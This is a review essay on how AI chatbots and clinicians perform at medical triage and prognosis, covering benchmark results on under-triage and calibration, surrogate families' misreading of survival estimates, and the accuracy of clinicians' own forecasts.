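In the most detailed reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the 52% to the only four vignettes for which the emergency department was the sole acceptable answer. Two describe ketoacidosis and two describe an asthma attack, with each condition presented once with measurements and once with symptoms alone. ChatGPT Health responded to 16 versions of each vignette and under-triaged 33 of the 64. It under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma cases but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases. Because the 52% averages these two very different rates, it does not describe either condition or emergencies in general.

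Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one version of all 60 vignettes to six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They kept the medical facts the same but varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, 4 emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter from A to D | 81.8% | 16.7% |
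| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter from A to D | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The free-text answers to the rewritten emergencies were less alarming than one might expect from the 50% figure. The models told the patient who had symptoms of ketoacidosis but no measurements that it looked like ketoacidosis. They advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The two language models that graded the replies had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all cases, the advice in 60% of the free-text replies depended on something the patient still had to find out.

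The label for the asthma case is also open to doubt. The physician on the research team who audited the replies didn't think a patient who could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler necessarily belonged in an emergency department.

So the 52% is not a stable measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health catches them reliably. The researchers couldn't test the product because it was unavailable in their region, and the results in the table come from one version of each case rather than 16. When they ran all 16 versions of each of the two symptom-only emergencies on two models, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when the text played down the symptoms. A dispute over the correct label can't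 explain this inconsistency, because the comparison is between versions of the same case.

OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and said that it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse Today, a British publication for doctors. The objection is fair, because the test told the system to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question, but it isn't evidence that the product does better in a real conversation. The company has also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people who ask it whether to go to hospital will act on the reply anyway.

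In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, its default model for free users, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. A good average on those tests doesn't show whether the patient with asthma now gets different advice. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the original vignettes on OpenEvidence, a rival tool for physicians that looks up sources before it answers. They reached a more favourable conclusion, which they state in their title, *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*.

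A larger test also found that free text changes the result. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 527 cases with a clear correct level of urgency, including some of the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. With multiple choice, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model, at 85.3%, and under-triaged 7.1% of cases. In conversation, it under-triaged 25.6%. All 12 models under-triaged more often and over-triaged less often in conversation than with multiple choice.

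Some of this difference may again come from grading. Two of the researchers independently graded 132 replies with the same scoring guide and agreed on the level of urgency for 73.3% of them. A worried patient could easily misread the urgency of a reply too.

### Noticing that information is missing

A nurse on a telephone line would ask the patient with asthma several questions before giving advice. CARE-Bench, another set of test cases, measures whether a model does this when it should. It reveals each case in stages, and at each stage the model must either ask for more information or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care.

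*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used CARE-Bench to test five models in September 2026. One, Jev, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each option on a fixed list and writes no text. The researchers asked the other four, all general language models, to write their probabilities. The table shows the results at 135 decision points from 62 cases. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four options, so giving each option 25% would score 0.75.

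| Model | Correct choices | Brier score | ECE | Need for information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 53.3% | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 of 37 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 57.0% | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.0% | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.6% | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 of 37 |
| Fixed base rates | 35.6% | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 of 37 |

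The last row shows a rule that ignores the patient. It always gives the four options the shares they had in a separate set of cases, so its first choice is always non-urgent care, with a probability of 36.5%. Non-urgent care was correct at 35.6% of the test points, so the rule's confidence and accuracy differ by 0.9 percentage points, and its ECE is far lower than that of any model. Yet it would give the same advice to someone with a cold and someone having a heart attack. This weakness shows up in the Brier score, on which four of the five models do better than the rule.

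A real model can get a low ECE in a similar way. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.025 for Laya-421M, a small decision model that judged whether patients needed immediate care. The model answered "no" for 85% of the vignettes and missed two thirds of the most urgent emergencies.

The models in the CARE-Bench study were much better at recognising urgency than at recognising when they lacked information. GPT-5.6-Sol chose urgent care at all 26 points that called for it, and Jev and DeepSeek Flash did so at 22. But at the 37 points where the models should have asked for more information, the best model did so at only 10.

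You and colleagues then asked Jev a separate question, whether the information was sufficient to recommend any kind of care. With a threshold of 50%, it now caught 36 of the 37 gaps but also raised 54 false alarms at the other 98 points. Asking at every point would have caught all 37 gaps, with 98 false alarms. A stricter threshold, chosen on other cases to keep false alarms to 10%, caught 26 gaps with 15 false alarms, a rate of about 15%.

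With the lenient threshold, the system therefore finds 10 more gaps than with the strict one but asks 39 more needless questions. For a patient with a rash, about four needless questions for each extra gap may be acceptable, because each takes only a few seconds. But a question can delay the ambulance for a patient with crushing chest pain, so a system should look for emergencies before it checks whether anything is missing.

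These results probably understate what the general models can do, because the researchers disabled or minimised the models' reasoning to compare fast settings that use little compute. But letting models write freely doesn't solve the problem. You et al. cite an earlier CARE-Bench result in which open-ended replies asked for clarification in only 33.5% of the cases that needed it.

Results also depend on how the task is defined. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the category for missing information allows conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a certain symptom appears. Jev recognised 154 of the 180 conversations in this category. Models may be better at recognising that an answer depends on missing information than at withholding advice until they have it.

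### Deciding only the clearer cases

A system can also decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the others for a longer assessment. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 decision models on 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones. The best models triaged 72.1% of the synthetic cases correctly. On the real cases, they agreed with an existing triage algorithm 56.1% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the algorithm may be wrong too.

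The models did better at spotting emergencies early. The best one reached an AUC of 0.87 using demographic details such as age and sex, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs. With an error margin of 5%, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the rest would continue answering questions. Bontrup concludes that decision models could shorten a symptom assessment but should not replace the current triage software.

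If the margin means that 5% of the decisions are wrong, 10,000 users would get about 5,000 early decisions, 250 of them wrong. Those 250 could be unneeded trips to hospital or missed heart attacks, which are much more serious, so a developer should set two thresholds. The system might send people to hospital above a risk of 20%, rule out an emergency below 0.5% and keep asking questions in between. Bontrup's suggestion that the margin be chosen separately for each setting would allow this.

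Picking the most likely label is a poor substitute for such thresholds. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a patient whose symptoms have three possible serious causes, with a combined probability of 30%. An insurer that pays for a test only if a serious cause is more likely than not would refuse to cover this patient's test. A triage system that reports only its most likely label can send the same patient home.

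A chatbot's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which cases are clear. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. A rule to refer patients to a human whenever the chatbot said it was unsure would not have caught any of the 23.

### When physicians disagree

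AcuityBench also includes cases without a clear correct answer. Five emergency physicians, from a panel of 20, judged each of 667 cases. They agreed little more often than they would by chance on 217 of them, nearly a third. Most of these (133) came from 362 questions that people had posted on Reddit, so cases can be unclear even when nobody designed them to be difficult.

Suppose three of five physicians would send a patient to the emergency department and the other two would have the patient see a doctor within 48 hours. A model that gives the emergency department 60% has predicted the vote correctly, but 60% is not the patient's chance of having an emergency. The same vote could arise in two ways. The physicians may all put the risk of something serious at 4% but disagree about how much risk justifies the emergency department, with three setting the threshold at 2% and two at 6%. Or they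 may share a threshold of 5% but disagree about the risk, with three putting it at 8% and two at 3%.

Patient records can settle a disagreement only if it is about the size of the risk and the probability refers to a defined event, such as respiratory failure within two days. "Needs emergency care" is not such an event, because it combines the risk with a judgment about how much risk warrants emergency care. Using hospital admission instead only partly solves this problem, because admission also depends on doctors' judgment.

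Vague questions produce errors even when the cases are clear. When researchers asked decision models "Does the patient require immediate care?", the models also answered yes for patients who were urgent but stable, for whom the test's correct answer was no. According to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, rewording the question raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 97%.

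A majority label hides disagreement among the physicians who voted. If 80% of all physicians would choose the emergency department, the majority of a random panel of five will choose it about 94% of the time. A model would have to output a probability of 94% to be calibrated against the panels' labels, even though one physician in five would choose differently.

Linzmayer and colleagues found that no model's answers closely matched the spread of the physicians' answers on the ambiguous cases, and that the models' answers were generally more concentrated. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the researchers asked each model five times to choose a single level, and repeated answers don't measure a probability. It would be fairer to ask each model how many of 100 physicians would choose each level.

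### People using the advice

Tests on written cases also leave out the person who has to describe the symptoms and act on the reply. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always adopt a correct suggestion.

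Better models may have narrowed this gap since then, but good scores on vignettes can't show that. Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found a similar lack of benefit from a language model. People chose the right level of care 54.8% of the time before consulting it and 54.2% afterwards. With a good symptom-assessment app, their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Kopka and colleagues explain that people use the technology to gather information but combine it and decide for themselves. An app that leads the user through a set of questions gathers information more systematically, which may be part of its advantage.

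### Whether to give a number, ask or defer

A question is worth asking if a plausible answer would move the risk across the threshold for acting. Suppose emergency care is worthwhile at a risk of 5%, and a person with diabetes who feels sick has a 4% risk of ketoacidosis based on what they have typed. A high result on a home ketone test would raise the risk to 40%, and a normal one would lower it to 0.5%. Of 100 such people, about 9 would have a high result. Without the test, the system would advise all 100 to stay home, including the 4 with ketoacidosis. With the test, it would send about 9 to hospital, including 3 or 4 of those 4.

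If the risk is already 30% and no answer could bring it below 5%, the system should send the person to hospital at once. Conditional advice is a reasonable compromise when the system can't be sure of getting a reply, but the advice has to cover people who can't or won't do the check. The models in the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues did this when they told the patient to go to hospital if they couldn't measure their ketones. Given how people fared in the randomised study, a system that can ask the question should ask it rather than leave the patient to apply a list of conditions.

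The system should defer to a nurse or doctor when the risk is close to the threshold and only an examination or laboratory test could settle it. It should also defer when nobody has tested it on similar patients. When it defers, it should say where to go and how soon, because "see a doctor" can mean tonight or next month. But a system that always defers sends people to appointments they don't need. Healthcare in Europe's *Reasoning like a human* reports that ChatGPT models gave correct self-care advice in only 13.4% of the cases that called for it. Instructions modelled on how people make decisions in practice raised this to nearly 30%, while accuracy on emergencies stayed high.

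A chatbot should give a percentage only if someone has checked its figures against the outcomes of similar patients, and it should name the event and the period. "About 2 in 100 people with these symptoms need hospital treatment within three days" meets that standard if records support it. Neither the model's confidence in its advice nor the share of physicians who would agree with that advice meets it. If a person asks for their chances and the chatbot has no tested figure, it should say so, and still tell them what to do tonight and which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance.

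## How families read a numeric prognosis

Many patients on life support can't speak for themselves, so a relative or friend, called a surrogate, decides for them. Even a well-calibrated estimate helps a surrogate only if they understand it roughly as the doctor meant it. Researchers usually check this by comparing three numbers: the chance of survival the doctor gives, the chance the surrogate thinks the doctor would give, and the surrogate's own estimate. The surrogate has misunderstood the doctor if the first two differ, and knowingly disagrees with what they think the doctor believes if the last two differ.

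### Good news and bad news

In 2012, Lucas Zier and colleagues gave 80 surrogates at three San Francisco hospitals 16 statements about a hypothetical patient and asked what chance of survival each one meant. The median answer for "90% chance of surviving" was 90%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 90% to 95%. For "5% chance of surviving" the median was 15%, and the middle half ran from 5% to 40%. Only 12 of the 80 read all three percentages (90%, 50% and 5%) accurately, according to The Hospitalist's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill*. The medical blog GeriPal reports that some surrogates took the grimmest statements to mean a 95% chance of survival or better.

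The researchers then interviewed 15 surrogates whose answers had become more hopeful as the stated prognosis got worse. They gave two main reasons. Some felt a need to express optimism when the outlook was poor, and some believed that the patient had qualities the doctor didn't know about, such as an unusual will to live. But seven of the 15 hadn't noticed the pattern in their answers and couldn't explain it.

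In *How are non-numerical prognostic statements interpreted*, Moyer, Siess and Bhinder also found that people read a prognosis more optimistically the poorer it was. Their 200 participants read statements without numbers, and took "they will definitely survive" to mean a chance of about 93%, so people seem reluctant to use the ends of the scale. That reluctance would raise their estimates after bad news and lower them after good news. It can't fully explain Zier's results, because his surrogates did not lower the 90% estimate.

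### Numbers, words and indirect answers

A numeric prognosis may be as easy to misread as a verbal one. Lee Char, Evans and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Trial of Two Methods to Disclose Prognosis*, randomly assigned 169 surrogates to one of two videos of a family meeting about a hypothetical patient. The doctor said the patient had a "10% chance of surviving" in one video and was "very unlikely" to survive in the other. On average, surrogates who heard the number thought the doctor put the chance at 17%, and those who heard the words thought 16%. Their own estimates averaged 22% and 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. About one in five surrogates gave an estimate more than 20 points above the doctor's.

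A few large errors, rather than many small ones, could explain why surrogates who heard "10%" answered 17% on average. If 91 of 100 surrogates had answered 10% and the other 9 had confused survival with death and answered 90%, the average would be about 17%. The standard deviation would be 23 points, close to the 22 that Lee Char and colleagues report. The remedy would then be to find the few people who had completely misunderstood, rather than to change the wording for everyone.

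In practice, doctors often give neither a number nor a clear phrase. In *Effect of Documenting Prognosis on the Information Provided to ICU Proxies*, Turnbull, Hayes and colleagues (2019) found that many intensive care doctors who expected a simulated patient to die did not tell the patient's daughter so. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, Oppenheim, Lee and colleagues (2020) took answers from four doctors in that trial who expected the patient to die and believed they had conveyed the risk. One doctor repeated all four answers word for word on video. Then 302 people who had a close relative with severe lung disease each watched one answer and imagined it was about their relative.

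| What the doctor did when asked what was most likely to happen | Doctor's estimate of survival, as the family member understood it | Family member's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the patient would most likely not survive | Baseline | Baseline |
| Said that many similar patients do not survive | 10 points higher | 9 points higher |
| Described the failing lungs and organs | 10 points higher | 8 points higher |
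| Turned to the patient's values and future decisions | 19 points higher | 19 points higher |

The 8- and 9-point differences in the last column could be due to chance. Some of the extra optimism was also a fair reading of what the doctor said. "Many" patients is fewer than "most", and someone who asks what will happen and hears about values hasn't received a prognosis. Yet in each of the four groups, more than 60% of participants felt confident that they knew what the doctor thought. Asking a family whether everything was clear is therefore a poor check, and asking them to explain what they heard in their own words works better.

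### Misunderstanding and disagreement at the bedside

Videos and questionnaires leave out the strain of a real decision. In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, White, Ernecoff and colleagues surveyed 229 surrogates and 99 physicians of 174 patients in four San Francisco intensive care units. Each patient had been on a ventilator for five days. The physician and the surrogate estimated the patient's chance of leaving hospital alive, within an hour of each other and without seeing the other's answer. Their estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points in 53% of cases. The surrogate was more optimistic by that margin in 43% of all cases and more pessimistic in 10%.

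Of the 122 cases with a gap of that size, 65 involved both misunderstanding and different beliefs, 38 only misunderstanding and 7 only different beliefs. Data were missing for the other 12. Misunderstanding played a part in 94% of the cases with full data, and different beliefs in 65%. The figure for misunderstanding is inflated because White and colleagues counted any difference at all, including a surrogate guessing 42% when the physician had written 40%. Also, one surrogate in five did not report having had a conversation about prognosis and could only guess at the physician's view.

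Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, asked about recovery to independence six months after a severe brain injury. They used a stricter definition of misunderstanding, counting it only if the family's guess was at least 20 points off. By this definition, 46% of families misunderstood the physician, and 54% were knowingly more optimistic.

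Talking with physicians helps surrogates understand the physician's prognosis. Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, analysed 137 recorded meetings about patients who had needed a ventilator for at least ten days. Surrogates and physicians answered questions about one-year survival immediately before and after each meeting. The surrogates' median error about the physician's estimate fell from 22 points to 15, although 42% were still off by 20 points or more. The physicians made similar mistakes about the surrogates' estimates and didn't improve, with 40% still off by at least 20 points after the meetings.

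The surrogates' own beliefs hardly moved. The table gives averages for the video experiment and the brain injury study, and medians for the meetings:

| Setting and outcome | Physician's estimate | What the family thought it was | Family's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, "10% chance of surviving" | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| Brain injury, independence at six months | 33% | 42% | 54% |
| Long ventilation, one-year survival, before the meeting | 58% | 75% | 90% |
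| Long ventilation, one-year survival, after the meeting | 60% | 70% | 89.5% |

In every row, the family thought the physician's estimate was higher than it was, and their own estimate was higher still. In the brain injury study, about 9 points of the average gap came from misunderstanding the physician's estimate and 12 from the family believing a higher one. Better explanation can reduce only the misunderstanding. The families in the meetings may have been unusually firm in their views, since they had already chosen to continue treatment for ten days or more.

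Vick and colleagues also counted how many of 13 recommended behaviours each physician showed, such as discussing prognosis or using the word "death". Across all the meetings, the count had no clear relation to how well surrogates understood. Among the 78 surrogates whose initial error was at least 20 points, each additional behaviour was associated with an error about 1.7 points smaller. That result comes from one of several exploratory analyses, so it needs to be replicated.

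### Poor numeracy

Difficulty with numbers explains some of the misunderstanding. In the 137 meetings, surrogates were off by another 1.5 points for each step down a 13-step health literacy scale. That implies an 18-point difference between the two ends of the scale, though the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 36 points.

The wording of the question may also make people's estimates less accurate. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* (Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues, 2022) covers 118 intensive care patients at a hospital in São Paulo. The researchers randomly asked surrogates and physicians for either the chance of survival or the chance of death, which carry the same information. Surrogates had an AUC of 0.69 when asked about survival and 0.56, close to guessing, when asked about death. Physicians scored between 0.79 and 0.85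 with either wording. With about 60 patients per version, the confidence intervals for the surrogates overlap widely (0.56 to 0.80 and 0.42 to 0.69), so the difference could be due to chance. Moyer and colleagues found no such effect when they compared statements about dying with statements about surviving.

Poor numeracy is a weak explanation for the optimism. Reading "5%" takes no more skill than reading "90%", and removing the number from the video did not change how surrogates understood it. The San Francisco surrogates studied by White and colleagues had a median score of 35 out of 36 on a health literacy test, yet more than half gave estimates that differed from the physician's by 20 percentage points or more.

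### Hope

Of the 71 interviewed surrogates in that study who were more optimistic than the physician, 34 described a need to keep up hope, for the patient's sake or their own. Nineteen cited religious belief. One said of the survey form, "I almost feel like if I circle 50%, then it may come true." Someone who answers in this spirit is not reporting a probability, so the number they circle may not be the one they would act on. GeriPal similarly objects to Zier's method because people facing a death can hope for survival while knowing at some level that the patient is dying, and a single number can't record both.

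This hope does not seem to come mainly from exhaustion and fear. In the trial by Oppenheim and colleagues, no participant was facing a decision in intensive care, yet about three quarters were more optimistic than they thought the doctor was. That share was much the same whichever answer they had heard.

Families can also lower an estimate to protect themselves. Some of the pessimistic surrogates in San Francisco said they were preparing themselves for a death, or would rather expect the worst and be pleasantly surprised.

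### Knowledge of the patient

Twenty-four of the 71 optimistic surrogates said that the patient had strengths unknown to the physician. They may sometimes be right. Suppose a doctor gives a man a 20% chance of survival, and his daughter knows that he recovered quickly from two similar illnesses that are missing from his records. If that history is twice as common among survivors as among patients who die, his odds of survival rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and his chance from 20% to 33%. The daughter's higher number would then be better than the doctor's. But calling the patient "a fighter" should not change the estimate if families say this as often about patients who die as about those who live.

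Families' private knowledge can't account for most of the gap between their estimates and the physicians'. Relatives know about weaknesses as well as strengths that the doctor has missed, and some pessimistic surrogates gave this as their reason. If physicians' estimates are about right on average, families with extra facts should revise them down roughly as often as up. But in San Francisco, 98 surrogates were more optimistic than the physician by 20 points or more, and only 24 were more pessimistic by that much. After brain injury, the figures were 99 and 19.

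Surrogates' estimates contain some information about survival. Their AUC for hospital survival in San Francisco was 0.74, compared with 0.83 for the physicians. Most of the surrogates had talked to a physician about the prognosis, so this doesn't show that they knew something the physicians didn't. A better test would compare patients whose physicians gave the same estimate and check whether those with more hopeful families survived more often.

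### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Many families don't believe that anyone can predict survival accurately. Zier, Burack and colleagues (2008) interviewed 50 surrogates for *Doubt and belief in physicians' ability to prognosticate during critical illness*, and 44 expressed doubt that physicians could do it. In the video experiment, surrogates who trusted physicians less gave estimates that differed more from what they thought the doctor believed.

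Doubt about the doctor's figure could explain why surrogates gave hopeful answers, because an estimate of 5% has much more room to rise than to fall. The 2012 study rejected this explanation, arguing that doubt should scatter answers at random. Suppose a surrogate thinks there is a one in ten chance that the doctor's figure is worthless, in which case the patient would do as well as the average intensive care patient. About 92% of the patients in the SOFA-2 study survived intensive care. The surrogate should then turn a stated 5% into 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 92%, or about 14%, and leave a stated 90% at 90%. The surrogates' median answers were very close to these figures, at 15% and 90%. If they answered with what they would believe after hearing the doctor, mild doubt would be enough to produce the typical response. It would not justify the extreme answers, since a surrogate would have to see a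 four in ten chance that the doctor's figure was worthless to get from 5% to 40%.

How much a family should doubt a prognosis depends on the case. In São Paulo, the physicians' estimates were well calibrated but the surrogates' were not, so a family there had good reason to trust the doctor. Families have more reason for doubt when doctors disagree. *Surrogate Decision Makers' Perspectives on Family Members' Prognosis after Intracerebral Hemorrhage* reports that 19% of surrogates received conflicting prognoses after a relative's brain bleed. In three cases, this changed a decision about surgery that might have saved the patient's life. Prediction models can also disagree. APACHE II and MPM II differed by more than 20 points for one patient in five.

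Physicians' record may also look better than it is, because a grim estimate can bring about the death it predicts. In the San Francisco study, 66 of the 75 patients who died did so after the withdrawal of life support, although the physicians had estimated survival if the current treatment continued. (A surrogate's grim estimate can be self-fulfilling too.)

Distrust may contribute to racial differences too. After brain injury, the odds of a gap of at least 20 points were about three times as high for families from racial minorities as for White families. Kiker and colleagues suggest that poorer communication and lower trust could both contribute, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

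### When a different number is a mistake

Physicians often confuse a family's disagreement with a prognosis with a misunderstanding of it. A surrogate who thinks the doctor said 50% when the doctor said 10% has misunderstood, and the doctor should correct this. A surrogate who knows the doctor said 10% but believes 25% may have a good reason, a bad one or no wish to state a probability at all. In the brain injury study, physicians tended to rate a family's understanding as poor when the family disagreed with them, not when the family had misunderstood. Nurses' ratings did track misunderstanding. *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, a 2025 survey, is therefore hard to interpret. In it, 88% of surrogates called their own understanding good or excellent, while 76% of physicians called surrogates' understanding fair or worse.

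Researchers disagree about whether doctors should try to change a hopeful belief. Zier and colleagues warned that unrealistic optimism can lead to treatment that protects the surrogate's feelings but doesn't reflect the patient's values. In *A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations*, White, Carson and colleagues (2019) found that surrogates' optimism was associated with longer life support before death. According to GeriPal, however, attacking a frightened person's hope can hurt them and damage their relationship with the staff, so doctors should support that hope while preparing the family for a death.

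A disagreement between the doctor's estimate and the family's matters most when it affects the decision. If the patient would want treatment to continue at either a 10% or a 25% chance of survival, nobody needs to settle which number is right. If he would want it at 25% but not at 10%, the doctor needs to find out why the family's number is higher. If the family knows facts about the patient that the doctor didn't, the doctor should revise the estimate. If the reason is hope, the doctor can ask what the patient would choose if the chance really were 10%, without challenging that hope.

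Better information may not be enough to change surrogates' choices. The 137 meetings came from a randomised trial of a web-based decision aid, tailored to each patient, in 13 intensive care units. I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019) reports that nearly all surrogates chose a more aggressive treatment goal than the aid suggested, although the aid used their own account of the patient's values. Pallimed's *Decision-Making in the ICU* (2019) concludes that the problem is the whole approach to surrogate decisions, not a lack of good information. The aid's suggestions could also have been wrong, since a few questions may not capture what a patient would want.

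### Prognoses from AI

Nearly all this evidence concerns estimates from physicians, or from videos and questionnaires that imitate them. In studies of AI prognosis, researchers have mostly asked people what they think of the idea. Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues came closest to a real test in *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models* (2023). They showed 15 patients with metastatic cancer and five family members a survival report that a machine learning model had produced for someone else. Every patient who completed the interview wanted the option of using the model in their own care. A stranger's survival curve is much easier to look at than one's own, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would take a bad result.

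In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (2026), Parsons, Buckley and colleagues described a model under development to 14 caregivers and 13 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Both groups liked that it could take in a large amount of data about a patient. Some participants feared that it would be wrong, or that its predictions would confuse patients or take away their hope. The interviewers told participants that the model was 90% accurate for life expectancy, but gave nobody a personal prediction. A patient who later hears that the model predicts a short life might misread the 90% as the chance of an early death.

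Some families hope AI will end the uncertainty. In *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, a focus group study, one parent recalled hearing repeatedly that the staff had no crystal ball, and asked whether AI would bring more clarity or only more information. Other parents worried about false hope and added stress.

Patients seem to trust AI less than they trust their doctors, and to use the doctors as a check on it. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, a survey of 110 men with prostate cancer, median trust was 8 out of 10 for urologists and 6 for AI. The questions were about managing the disease, not about prognosis. One woman interviewed for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026) said her confidence in a chatbot grew because it usually agreed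 with her physician. Such agreement is a sensible check on general advice but a weak check on a personal risk, because a chatbot and a physician who rely on the same published averages can agree and both be wrong about her.

None of these studies gave families an AI estimate for their own relative and then measured how they interpreted it. The objection that a doctor "doesn't know him" applies at least as strongly to a program, so families may discount its number even more. They may also discount it less, because they don't suspect a program of having a pessimistic temperament. Researchers could test this by repeating the video experiment with the same 10% in both versions, presented as the doctor's own estimate in one and a computer's in the other.

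## How clinicians read and use risk estimates

Doctors and nurses already have their own view of a patient when they see a predicted risk. A fair test of a model therefore compares its predictions with those staff would have made without it.

### Clinicians' own predictions

In the best-known study of doctors' forecasts, *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients they had just referred to Chicago hospices would live. Only 20% of the predictions were within about a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too long and 17% too short. Even with a margin of a factor of two, only 34% were accurate.

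On average, predicted survival in the Chicago study was 5.3 times actual survival. A few extreme errors pull that average up. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives the study's median prediction as 77 days and its median survival as 24 days, a ratio of about 3. Thirteen of the review's comparisons found that clinicians overestimated survival, and five found that they underestimated it.

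The doctors gave these predictions to researchers, not to patients, so a wish to be kind when talking to patients can't explain the errors. Doctors who had known a patient for longer were more often wrong. Christakis and Lamont suspect personal investment in the outcome, and suggest a second opinion from a doctor with less contact. But they report that the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction rose 12% with each year of acquaintance, and attachment would more naturally produce overly optimistic ones.

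In intensive care, staff tend to be too pessimistic about survival. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (Boeck, Pargger and colleagues, 2023) covers 961 patients on ventilators in Austria, France and Switzerland, 26% of whom died within 28 days. For each patient, a nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor marked the chance of survival on a scale from 0 to 100. The AUC was 0.74 for nurses, 0.78 for junior doctors and 0.75 for senior doctors. Models that combined all the useful measurements had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.72 on new patients, and SOFA had an AUC of 0.64.

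The staff ranked patients at least as well as the models, but their probability estimates were inaccurate. When they put the chance of survival between 0 and 60%, the actual survival rate was about 20 percentage points higher, so about 40% of patients given a 20% chance survived. The true error may be larger, because predicting that a patient will die can make death more likely.

Most other hospital studies also found that clinicians overestimate risk. In *PREMIUMS* (Depauw, Bogaert and colleagues, 2022), staff at a university hospital in Ghent, Belgium, put the average risk of death in intensive care at 15.1%, but 8.5% of the patients died there. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* reports that surgeons overestimated deaths in five of the six studies where this could be checked. In *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, clinicians'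 919 predictions of death within a year were too high and also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.55.

A London study seems to contradict this, but its staff had to choose one of seven outcomes, from no symptoms to death, rather than state a risk of death. Mc Lernon, Frings and colleagues (2023), in *Doctors and nurses subjective predictions of 6-month outcome*, collected 324 predictions for 52 patients with bleeding in the brain. Doctors predicted death in 12% of their forecasts and nurses in 13%, but 36% of the patients died within six months. A doctor torn between moderate disability and death may choose severe disability, so the share of predicted deaths isn't an average of stated risks.

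Another reason some doctors do better may be that they are asked about a group of similar patients, rather than when one person will die. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to estimate the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would reach. These worst-case, middle and best-case estimates were well calibrated for 102 people with incurable cancer. For example, about 10% of the patients died sooner than their worst-case estimate.

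Clinicians' confidence also gives some indication of their accuracy. In a 2017 study of 303 intensive care patients, summarised by the American Hospital Association, physicians and nurses were more accurate when they felt sure of a prediction. In the Turkish aneurysm study, by contrast, GPT-5.5 Thinking's stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions.

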